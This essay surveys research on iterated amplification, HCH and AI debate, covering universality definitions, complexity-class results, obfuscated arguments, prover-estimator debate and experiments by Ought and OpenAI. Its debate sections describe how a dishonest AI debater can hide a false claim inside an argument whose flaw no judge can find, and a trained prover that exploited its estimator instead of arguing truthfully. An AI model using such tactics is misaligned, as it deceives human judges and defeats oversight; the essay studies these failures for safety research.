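By 2019 Christiano had a more exact way to ask whether a group can understand what some other reasoner knows. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* defines what it means for one set of beliefs to be better informed than another, from the point of view of a judge. Write 𝔼 for the judge's expectations, 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for the two sets of beliefs, X for any bounded quantity and Φ for any suitably simple fact about the two sets. Then 𝔼¹ *dominates* 𝔼² if

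𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

In words, the judge always adopts the estimates in 𝔼¹, even after learning what 𝔼² contains. If the judge learns that the chance of rain is 70% under 𝔼¹ and 20% under 𝔼², the judge gives rain a 70% chance.

A question-answering system *epistemically dominates* a computation if its stated answers dominate every set of beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to the computation. For a chess program, these beliefs include whatever its moves imply about who is winning. A system is *ascription universal* if it can epistemically dominate every computation, using a budget that depends on the computation's complexity. Christiano wanted the budget to be only slightly larger than what the computation itself uses.

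Zhu (2019), in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, tested the definition on Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for sudden insights, who recorded nearly 3,900 results, nearly all of which have turned out to be correct. Zhu imagined an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Later mathematicians could verify most of Ramanujan's results by explicit steps, so HCH could probably verify the prover's results too. But Zhu saw no reason why breaking reasoning into explicit verbal steps should reproduce the intuitions that led Ramanujan to his results, and knew of no mathematician since who had reasoned in his style.

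One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500 and the house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan heard the puzzle and gave a continued fraction that solved the whole class of problems. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and when he asked himself which one, it came to his mind.

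The two sums are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2. With u = 2n + 1, this becomes u² − 8x² = 1, a case of Pell's equation. Any solution (u, x) gives another, (3u + 8x, u + 3x). Starting from (3, 1), this rule gives (17, 6), (99, 35) and (577, 204), so the street has 288 houses and the house is number 204. People who know only algebra could check every line, but they would be much less likely to think of introducing u or to look for a rule that turns one solution into the next.

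A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argued that the stories exaggerate how strange Ramanujan's thinking was. An experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation here within a minute and would immediately associate it with continued fractions, a major theme of Ramanujan's work. In another famous story, he remarked from a hospital bed that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways, but he had written this in a notebook before he came to Cambridge. Bruce Berndt, who proved each of the 3,542 theorems in the pre-Cambridge notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

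This takes most of the mystery out of Ramanujan, but it helps HCH less than it may seem to. The commenter attributes Ramanujan's speed to the hundreds or thousands of hours he had spent on one area of mathematics, which a person with one day can't have. Zhu's objection therefore applies to any ordinary expert who sees connections after years of practice, not only to a genius with inexplicable visions. HCH might still manage without the expert's intuition if it can reach the same results by slower steps, but that again raises the question of how much work those steps would take.

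In another reply, the commenter found it plausible that HCH could take the prover apart, find out why its methods work and then reason in the same way, but doubted that this would be quick. Christiano's working assumption was that HCH with a budget of kN, for some modest constant k, dominates any computation that it could simulate with a budget of N. If N is a million steps and k is ten, HCH has ten million steps. But understanding an unfamiliar algorithm might require new theory, and the number of steps needed might grow with the square of N or faster. A million steps of computation would then take a trillion steps or more to understand, so HCH could understand the prover in principle but not within its budget.

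### Is there a universality threshold?

Christiano's confidence that people will converge to good enough answers depends on a hypothesis about a *universality threshold*. The hypothesis is that a reasoner above some minimum ability can work out anything if it reflects for long enough, because every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones, while extra thinking time soon stops helping a reasoner below that minimum. Zhu reports that Christiano thinks chimpanzees are below the threshold and most humans past some level of intelligence are above it.

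Zhu supported the hypothesis with a thought experiment about IQ. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, which seems feasible because people with lower IQs made most of the progress in mathematics. Suppose also that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in two billion years (2,000 × 100³).

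The arithmetic is correct, but using these ratios assumes most of what the argument is meant to show. If we continue the ladder downwards in the same way, we eventually reach a chimpanzee, who by hypothesis never proves the theorem. The pattern must fail at some rung, and the argument gives no reason to think that it fails below 120. The person on the ladder also lives for two billion years and keeps whatever fluency they develop. HCH would replace them with some 730 billion people who live for a day each, and Yudkowsky disputed that this substitution works. The theorem is also a convenient example, because someone who can follow rules could in principle prove it without understanding anything about it, by listing every possible formal proof and checking each one until a correct one turns up.

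*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a later essay, makes a sharp threshold seem less strange by comparing it to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation. A Turing-complete system can model any other such system, while one that falls just short is qualitatively weaker, so a small difference in rules can remove a ceiling altogether. But people with pencils and enough paper are already Turing-complete, and Yudkowsky's test excludes that way of succeeding. Christiano needs a threshold for understanding, and no theorem establishes that one exists.

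The evidence from animals is also ambiguous. A very large number of chimpanzees would presumably not develop algebra, which suggests that some reasoners have a ceiling. This is equally consistent with humans having crossed a threshold and having no ceiling, or with every species having a ceiling and ours being higher. The history of science supports Christiano's view somewhat more, since people with roughly the same brains went from counting to general relativity. However, each of them had decades to learn, and in the natural sciences they could also test their ideas against the world.

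A counterexample to ascription universality is easier to describe than one to the threshold itself. Christiano considers a program that searches for a rule that correctly predicts many past observations, then applies it to new cases. We have good reason to trust such a rule even if we don't understand it, so HCH has to be able to recover what the rule implies. If the rule works by a short series of deductions from axioms, HCH can check that the axioms explain the past data, come to believe them, and follow the deductions. The task is harder if the rule simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it. The simulation then implies a great deal about what they will do, but HCH has to infer facts about people from the positions of atoms. A counterexample would be a rule that predicts well but whose consequences HCH can't recover on anything like the same budget.

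Researchers could look for that kind of failure because the budget limits how long they have to wait. The threshold hypothesis has no such limit. If a team fails to invent Hessian-free optimisation in a month, defenders of the hypothesis can say that the team needed a year. On Zhu's ladder, even someone comfortably above the threshold may need two billion years.

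## 2018 to 2025: what complexity theory says about a tree of limited reasoners

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows as the questions get longer. Since 2018, researchers have used it to calculate what a tree of limited reasoners could do if every reasoner did its small job perfectly. Their results are more exact than arguments about Ramanujan or chimpanzees, but they depend on assumptions that no person or model meets.

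Three classes of problem matter most here. *P* contains the problems a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Sorting a list is in P. *PSPACE* puts this kind of limit on memory but not on time, so a program may run for exponentially many steps if it keeps reusing the same memory. *EXP* allows exponentially many steps and has no separate limit on memory. For a question of length 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is also in EXP. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P. Nearly all of them believe that PSPACE is also larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

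### A formula that a tree of clerks can evaluate

A *quantified Boolean formula* is a statement about variables that are each 0 or 1, with "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃) in front of every variable. For example, ∀x∃y(x ≠ y) means that for every value of x, some value of y differs from it.

A tree of clerks can evaluate such a formula without understanding it. Each clerk takes the first variable, sets it to 0 in one copy of the formula and to 1 in another, and gives each copy to a helper. If the variable came with ∀, the clerk reports "true" only if both helpers do (AND). If it came with ∃, one "true" is enough (OR). Here, the top clerk asks about ∃y(0 ≠ y) and ∃y(1 ≠ y):

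- For ∃y(0 ≠ y), the helper finds that 0 ≠ 0 is false and 0 ≠ 1 is true, and reports "true".
- For ∃y(1 ≠ y), the helper finds that 1 ≠ 0 is true and 1 ≠ 1 is false, and also reports "true".

The top clerk combines the two reports with AND, so the formula is true. If we swap the order of the quantifiers and write ∃y∀x(x ≠ y), each helper combines one true and one false result with AND and reports "false". The top clerk then also reports "false", which is correct because no single y differs from both values of x.

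With 30 variables, the tree has 2³⁰ leaves, or about a billion, but each clerk only fills in a value and combines two answers. Iterated amplification with perfect distillation would add one variable per round and handle all 30 after 30 rounds.

An efficient program can translate any problem in PSPACE into one of these formulas. Many two-player games have the same structure, since a player can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is another move, and so on. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei used this connection in 2018, when they proposed debate as a training method and showed that ideal debaters could convince a limited judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE.

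### Hubinger's results

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) applied this kind of analysis to amplification. Hubinger modelled the person as a program that can solve every problem in P and nothing harder. The person can consult the model during training, and the model can be arbitrarily powerful. A training scheme *accesses* a class if, for every problem in the class, the person has some strategy that makes any perfectly trained model answer that problem correctly. The person doesn't need to be able to check the answers.

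A model that only imitates the person accesses P. Hubinger first proved that weak HCH, in which people exchange ordinary text, accesses at least PSPACE. In his proof, each question contains the complete state of a Turing machine, including everything on its tape. The person carries out one step and asks a helper to continue. This works because a PSPACE machine's tape stays short enough to copy into a question, however long the machine runs.

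A machine that runs for exponential time can fill a tape too long to fit in any message. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which Hubinger posted later in July 2020, solves this by never writing out the tape. To find the machine's state after step 1,000, a person asks three questions about step 999: what state the machine was in and which symbol it was reading, which symbol was to the left, and which was to the right. The person then looks up the answer in the machine's table of rules. Each question leads to questions about step 998, and so on back to the start. The questions stay short because even a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

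Strong HCH goes further because messages can contain pointers, which let a person carry out one step of the machine without reading the rest of the tape, as in the scheme Ought described. This removes the limit on the tape, so strong HCH accesses *R*, the class of problems that some program always eventually answers correctly. R is much larger than EXP but excludes some problems, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

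The proofs for PSPACE and EXP need trees of very different depths. In the proof for PSPACE, a formula with 30 variables needs 30 levels. In the proof for EXP, each level goes back only one step of the computation, so a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs about 2¹⁰⁰ levels, and a loop that adds one level per round would need as many rounds. If the number of levels in weak HCH grows only polynomially, the tree can't get beyond PSPACE, because a single computer could work through it one branch at a time and reuse its memory. So the PSPACE result is more relevant to a loop that somebody might run.

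Hubinger's idealised person also has abilities that real people lack. One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* pointed out that nobody can multiply a trillion numbers together, although the task is in P, and that people can solve small instances of problems that are probably outside P.

A more serious difficulty is that the person in the proofs already has the right program for each problem. A problem is in P if an efficient program for it exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Another commenter gave the example of ignoring the input and printing a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which is in P because a program could have the proof built in. The theorems therefore show that a tree can carry out a procedure, but not that the people in it could invent one, which is what Yudkowsky's test with Hessian-free optimisation was about.

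### Where distillation has to fail

In the proofs, the model can be as powerful as it needs to be, but a real network performs a limited number of operations per call. A network of fixed size can't take a long enough formula as input. Even if developers could use larger networks for longer formulas, with size growing only polynomially, complexity theorists don't believe that such networks could evaluate every quantified formula. If they could, a long series of complexity classes that theorists expect to be different would be the same. Nobody has proved that it's impossible, though.

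If the theorists are right, iterated amplification must eventually fail on these formulas at the distillation step. If a model handles every formula with k variables, a person with two calls to it can handle every formula with k + 1. But at some point no network of the permitted size can give all those answers in a single call. The fixed point Ω could still evaluate every formula, but the trained models would not reach it. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can compute more by writing out intermediate steps than it can in one pass, but there is still a limit if the number of steps may grow only polynomially.

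A commenter applied this to safety, arguing that if nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, nobody can build the perfectly trained model in the proofs, so an argument that the perfect model would be safe doesn't establish that a real one is. Hubinger agreed with the gist but didn't think it was necessarily bad news for these schemes, since it means researchers need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

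For capability, it matters a lot that the limit concerns the worst case. Consider this formula with 30 variables:

∀x₁∃y₁ … ∀x₁₅∃y₁₅ (x₁ ≠ y₁ and … and x₁₅ ≠ y₁₅)

This formula's tree has a billion leaves, but anyone who understands the two-variable version can see that the formula is true, because each y can be set to the opposite of the x before it. A small network could learn this rule. The worst-case result implies only that some formulas have no such shortcut, and we don't know how many questions in engineering or law resemble those formulas. A commenter gave the example of estimating a wind turbine design's efficiency. If a general AI did this by inventing a faster way to solve the equations, then the problem never needed exponential work, and people just hadn't written the faster program yet.

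We also can't assume that typical cases are always easy. Nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to factor the product of two large random primes, and RSA encryption relies on this.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the recursive form of debate, one AI breaks its answer into smaller claims, an opponent picks one to attack, and they repeat this until a human can judge the remaining claim. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which people played the debaters and argued about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and thought it might be an important limitation for both debate and iterated amplification.

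They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can show that the number isn't prime with a quick test that doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could factor the number. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting each range in two, 20 rounds produce about a million ranges, and at most two of them contain a factor.

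Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this argument to succeed. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof behind the test, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake would be some evidence that the proof is sound. The general method they describe for dishonest debaters is harder to expose. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is, so exactly one of the two is false and neither debater knows which. The debater can defend each claim by the same method, which gives one false claim out of four, then one out of eight. After 20 rounds, it is one out of about a million, and a judge who checks 1,000 at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

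As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had been studying. The judge couldn't identify them by their length, because honest arguments were long too. Two honest ones had about 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree written out. The judge also often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim for the honest side to win.

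A reply under *Debate update* describes the equivalent for amplification, a decomposition containing questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Unless somebody expands the whole tree, an overseer can't always tell such a tree with a wrong answer at the top from a sound tree with the right answer. This is a serious problem for iterated amplification because distillation was supposed to remove the need to run the whole tree.

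The theoretical loss is also large, because debate reaches PSPACE only if the debaters have unlimited computing power. If they are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions about problems in *MA*, the class whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check with a randomised program. Barnes and Christiano considered this a practical problem as well. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in a conclusion but unable to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could follow at every step. The expert's confidence may come from years of working on cases, as Ramanujan's speed probably did.

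### Writing everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring one debater to write out the complete argument. The opponent names a step it claims is wrong, and a human judges only that step. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because it can see every step and check each one.

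They also covered cases in which people disagree. Suppose a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning estimates a 3/4 chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in some study. If the opponent disputes this, raters examine the study, and the debater wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 3/4. This version also requires that small errors in the estimates don't add up to a large change in the conclusion. If an error can grow by a factor of K by the time it reaches the conclusion, the number of human judgments needed grows with K². For an argument of T steps, debate no longer reduces the number of judgments once K reaches the square root of T.

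The theorems apply only if the argument has a complete written form of polynomial length that careful people could check. The debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately, and those judgments must be sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed relaxing each of these conditions as an open problem.

They used two debaters because the classic theorems on checking a single powerful prover fail when the computation must consult a black box, such as a person's judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended efficient single-prover methods to such computations.

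*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains that even a polynomial length can be far too long in practice. If an AI system's reasoning takes a million steps and the version that people can check grows with the square of that, the checkable version has a trillion steps. The debaters then have to split the problem up again and explore only part of it, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again. In May 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, still said that debate needed a solution to obfuscated arguments.

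### Putting a probability on every claim

A month later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a protocol that keeps the recursion. A prover, Alice, splits her answer into claims. An estimator, Bob, gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Bob's own probabilities for the next set of claims settle the bet in every round but the last, when a human judgment settles it.

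Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives every claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that his figure is too low for some claim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so her average gain is zero. Betting that it's too high also gives her zero on average. Alice therefore can't profit from the flaw, even though Bob hasn't found it. The rest of her reward depends on how well her original answer agrees with Bob's estimate for the whole question, so a false answer that Bob considers unlikely earns little.

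Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can defend himself this way against any strategy of Alice's without using much more computation than she does. But the bound on his work grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split. With ten claims, it includes a factor of about a million, so each split has to stay small.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she can answer every claim that comes up and her argument is *stable*. Stability means that if the probability of each claim changes by less than some small ε, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than a fixed fraction of ε (one half in the main theorem). An argument with 100 claims that must all be true isn't stable. If Bob lowers each of them from 100% to 99% and treats them as independent, the conclusion drops to 37%. If there are three independent pieces of evidence and any two are enough, the same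 change leaves the conclusion at 99.97%. For questions that nearly always have stable arguments of this kind, a model at the protocol's equilibrium answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 4ε.

A dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument, so the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. However, an honest Alice can lose with an unstable argument even if every line is correct. The protocol therefore handles obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting sound arguments that resemble them, possibly including long proofs in which every line is essential. Rejecting sound arguments is a substantial drawback when the question is how much amplification can reach.

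Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a prover can make an argument stable by deciding each claim by a vote over many pieces of evidence. This works if the pieces of evidence are independent, so safety also depends on their independence, which the protocol doesn't check. For example, ten studies might all support a claim because they share one faulty dataset.

The theorem also describes only what happens at equilibrium, which training might not reach. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The prover didn't learn to argue truthfully. Either the pair settled into uninformative exchanges or the prover exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what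 gradient-based training can learn. That may be right, but the model's weakness could also explain the result, since the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even in runs without any training.

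## 2018 to 2022: the first tests, on small networks and on people

Distillation could fail even if the theory behind it is sound, because the network starts out answering at random and its own answers shape its training data. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether a network could learn reliably in this way when nobody gave it the correct answers. They weren't trying to find out how far amplification can go.

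### Five puzzles with the method supplied

The experiments used five puzzles with exact answers. In one, a fixed rule reorders 64 items, and the network has to find where an item ends up after the rule is applied up to 63 times. In another, it has to find the distance between two points on a map with 64 points and 128 one-way links.

Suppose the question is where the item in position 5 ends up after 13 rounds. The first subquestion in the decomposition is where it is after six rounds, and the answer is position 40. The second is where an item in position 40 ends up after six rounds, and the answer is position 17. The last step is to look up where a single round sends the item in position 17. So a network that can handle six rounds can help with 13, and one that can handle 31 can help with 63.

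The training loop ran four processes at the same time:

1. A hand-written program, standing in for the person, splits questions into subquestions. The network answers these, and the program combines the answers.
2. A second network learns to imitate the program's choices.
3. The imitator, with copies of the first network as helpers, answers many more questions.
4. The first network learns to give those answers in a single call.

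At first the imitator correctly answers only questions that need no help from the network, such as those about two or three rounds. Once the network has learned to answer these, the imitator can use its answers to work out questions about four to seven rounds, and so on up to 63.

The method for finding distances does more than split a question into smaller ones. To find the first step towards a destination, the program gets a suggestion from the network. It gets a second suggestion from the network or by picking a neighbouring point at random, then uses the network to estimate distances and keeps the suggestion that seems closer to the destination. Random guesses can improve this way because the program can always check whether two points are directly linked.

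The loop learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a network trained on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of examples with correct answers, while the loop called the hand-written program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle. Amplification and distillation each lost a little accuracy at every level, but not enough to stop the process.

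This was good evidence that the loop can be stable, but much weaker evidence about how much capability it can produce, because Christiano and colleagues had written a correct method for each puzzle into the program, and the program got perfect answers whenever it looked up a basic fact. The experiment shows that a network can learn a known algorithm from its individual steps, but not that the loop can discover one. The network may have found its own shortcuts for computing the answers, as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, but the supplied method determined which answers it learned.

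They also said the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. They expected that people could, partly because the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the network still has something better than itself to learn from. Their other reason was that human organisations often do far better than individuals.

### Ten minutes each

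Ought (2018) wanted to test the part that the hand-written programs had replaced. In its Factored Cognition project, it investigated whether people can answer a difficult question together when each handles a small piece without knowing the larger context.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* page lists relay programming among the project's experiments. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor, then handed over to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The chain ended when somebody entered the right answer, which the website could check.

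Ought expected the relay to be much slower than one person working alone. Rohin Shah was more pessimistic, and predicted before anyone had played that one of the harder puzzles would take a relay more than fifty times as long as it would take him. He thought the relay might never solve it unless one player could do the whole puzzle in ten minutes.

The relay ran from September to November 2018. The 103 volunteer programmers put in 48 hours of work in total, starting 40 puzzles and solving four. The longest chain had 41 players, who made substantial progress but never found a mistake confined to one line of code. Each player's ten minutes were not long enough to understand both the puzzle and a program that large.

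These results are better than they look, because many chains stopped before they had used much more time than one person would have needed. Forty-eight hours over 40 puzzles is an average of 72 minutes each, and Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle working alone. Ought had not run a careful comparison, and concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players, who might improve as they learned to divide the work.

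The players' experiences are more informative than the success rate. One recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step, and running out of time before adding anything. Critics had raised this problem in theory, arguing that some knowledge is too large to hand over. The same player made good progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. That task required no understanding of the puzzle, although somebody had to understand the puzzle well enough to see that it needed such a test.

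A relay is also a poor model of HCH, because it is a single chain and every player has to take in the original problem. Ought moved on to trees, in which each person sees only one question.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can tell true claims from false ones when each sees only part of the argument. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then built the best case for the claim from subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true.

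Ought collected 2,722 judgments in the experiment and analyzed 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. An argument passed only if every step passed. Ought combined the judges' estimates for each step using a percentile and a threshold. For example, a step might pass if the 25th percentile of its estimates was above 50%.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Judges were 65% accurate when they also saw one level of quotes, and 69% accurate when they saw subclaims as well. These full arguments convinced the judges of 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. A judge who rejected every claim would have been 51% accurate.

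Even this modest result is fragile, because Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data. Other settings lowered accuracy for full arguments to 59% or 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. Ought also listed flaws in the design: its own employees wrote the claims, the same person wrote each claim and its argument, and judges of full arguments sometimes saw more text than the other judges.

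Ought said the results didn't show whether two levels were better than one. Amplification depends on deeper trees being able to do things that shallower ones can't. Ought hoped to show later that accuracy rises with depth, and expected that trees with five levels would eventually handle a larger set of claims.

The individual mistakes are worth more than the averages. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotes in its favour called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and one of them was a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review. Ought described the pattern with probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quote and t the full text, then

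P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who sees only the quote is right to find the claim fairly likely. Asking twenty more judges would even out careless mistakes but wouldn't help here, since all would lack the same context. A larger tree might succeed if it included a separate question about each activist's age. But someone would first have to suspect that "kids" was misleading, and the person who sees the quote has little reason to.

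Ought proposed several improvements, including letting the second expert object in their own words, but had not tried them. Years later, in a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Dai asked whether it was the last report on the subject. He didn't find the results very conclusive and could find nothing more recent.

### Summaries of summaries

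The most ambitious test of the period used a real language model on a real task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to summarise whole novels. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, but the books it trained on averaged more than 100,000 words.

A fixed program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. At a factor of seven, a book of 100,000 words shrinks to about 14,000 words, then 2,000, then 300. The model's input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which covered some of the story so far.

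People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and reinforcement learning trained it to write the kind they preferred. At every level they judged a summary only against the model's input, so they never had to read the book. Higher up the tree, that input was a set of shorter summaries. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting data on whole books directly would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

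To test the result, they took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two people read each book, wrote a summary of it and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores, but the model's summaries were significantly worse on average.

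The comparison between levels matters more for the question of how far amplification can go. Summaries of whole books scored much lower than the summaries of passages they were built from, because mistakes at each level carried over into the next. (EleutherAI, a research group, found the same pattern in arithmetic, where GPT-3's accuracy when working step by step fell from 66% to 17% as expressions went from one level of nesting to three.) Training on the whole tree was no better than training on only the first dozen or so passages and the summary that joined them. The last model that Wu and colleagues trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

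Some of the errors came from cutting up the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, which the rest of the chapter shows is an invitation to dance. The model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A model trained only on human examples, summarizing Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, mentioned a woman called Laura who had breast cancer without explaining who she was, then went straight to American policy in the Middle East.

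Wu and colleagues were more worried about meaning that isn't in any one passage. If resentment between two characters builds up through small remarks in thirty chapters, each remark may be too minor to include in its chapter's summary. The model then can't connect the remarks when it reaches the top of the tree, because the summaries have left them out. Mystery novels pose a related problem, because a detail can look unimportant until the end of the book explains it.

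HCH might remedy this because, unlike in the fixed program, the person at the top could ask every part of the tree how the two characters treat each other. Wu and colleagues thought that learning how to split the task might solve some of these problems, but not necessarily the one with scattered clues. The person at the top has to think of asking about resentment, and they have no reason to if the summaries leave it out.

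The experiment also did not run the full loop. Wu and colleagues did not distill the tree into a model that reads a book and summarises it in one call, because this would have needed a model with a much larger input. People supplied judgments at every level, so the model had an outside signal throughout. The result shows that decomposition can greatly reduce the human effort needed to give feedback on a difficult task, but it gives little reason to expect quality to keep rising as the tree gets taller.

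### Wentworth's case against factoring problems

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that nobody should have needed these experiments to see that the approach would fail. He labelled his essay a rant and said that his considered opinions were kinder. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy, and said that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly people divide up intellectual work. He wrote that most bureaucrats mean well, and that their organisations fail because coordination is scarce and work is hard to pass from one person to another without losing something.

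In one of Wentworth's everyday examples, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but little about law works with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. He expected an owner with legal training to write a much better contract than the two of them together. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and there is still no general solution. One reader added an example from engineering, where the best way to fix a problem with a laser is sometimes to change an algorithm, which is hard to notice unless one person understands both lasers and algorithms.

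Wentworth read Ought's relay as confirmation. A participant had told him that players spent most of their time catching up and repeating work, until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. This is a second-hand account, and Ought published an example in which players did build quickly on each other's work. Four solved puzzles are too few to show which was typical. Wentworth also complained that in the papers with decent results, researchers had picked tasks that are easy to split and had fixed the method of splitting in advance, which fairly describes both the puzzles and the book summaries.

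Other readers objected that companies achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth agreed that many problems can be divided, as on assembly lines, but he claimed that some can't, and that a plan that divides everything fails if even one crucial subproblem can't be divided. The success of large companies is weak evidence against this claim, because companies tend to grow where the work can be divided.

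Dai questioned whether the comparison with companies works. Economists attribute most of the waste in organisations to members wanting different things, and copies of one person would not have this problem. Wentworth replied that, in his experience, start-ups of about twenty people who shared a goal had still struggled to coordinate. Shah added that a tree of copies needs to learn a good procedure for working together only once, while a company has to teach it to every employee. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if the plan depends on it, researchers should be testing such procedures on people now.

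In a different reply, a commenter argued that Wentworth had shown HCH to be inefficient, which nobody disputed, but not incapable. Because HCH was never meant to be efficient, it could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. Many teams could try different approaches to a question, criticise each other and fail more often than they succeed, much as scientists do. With distillation, this would multiply the human effort in training only by a constant factor.

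Wentworth answered that more checking can't fix some failures. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud probably can't tell who is able to judge experts either, so delegating the choice leaves them with the same problem. If the person at the top words the question badly, nobody below can know what they meant. The people in the tree also have to decide what to check, and if they overlook an important question, only an observer who already knows that question could notice.

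The film reviews fit Wentworth's answer better than the relay does. In the relay, a reviewer with more time could have found the faulty line of code by running the program on small cases, so extra checking would probably have helped. In the film reviews, the judges who read about "kids" could have spent much longer checking the quote and still accepted the claim.

The commenter's solution was for the person at the top to pass the question on unchanged, without splitting it, to whole communities of researchers, who could ask about anything ambiguous and look at the original context. This might work for an HCH of unlimited size, run by a carefully chosen team. The commenter accepted that the case is harder to make for iterated amplification, because such elaborate structures are impractical in a loop that somebody has to train.

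## Language models that split problems, 2022 to 2026

The structures that defenders of HCH described needed more patient, careful people than anyone could hire. Language models made such structures feasible, because a program can call a model a million times and give each call exactly the text it needs. The experiments in this section test only the amplification half of the loop. They improve a model's answers without changing its weights, so the improvement doesn't carry over to the next question.

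### Why written steps help

A transformer sends every token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. A model with 100 layers can therefore do roughly 100 operations in sequence before it has to output a token, however hard the question is. Each layer does many operations in parallel, but this helps little in a long calculation where every step needs the previous step's result. Writing out intermediate steps helps because each new token is fed back into the first layer. A thousand written tokens allow up to a thousand times as many operations in sequence.

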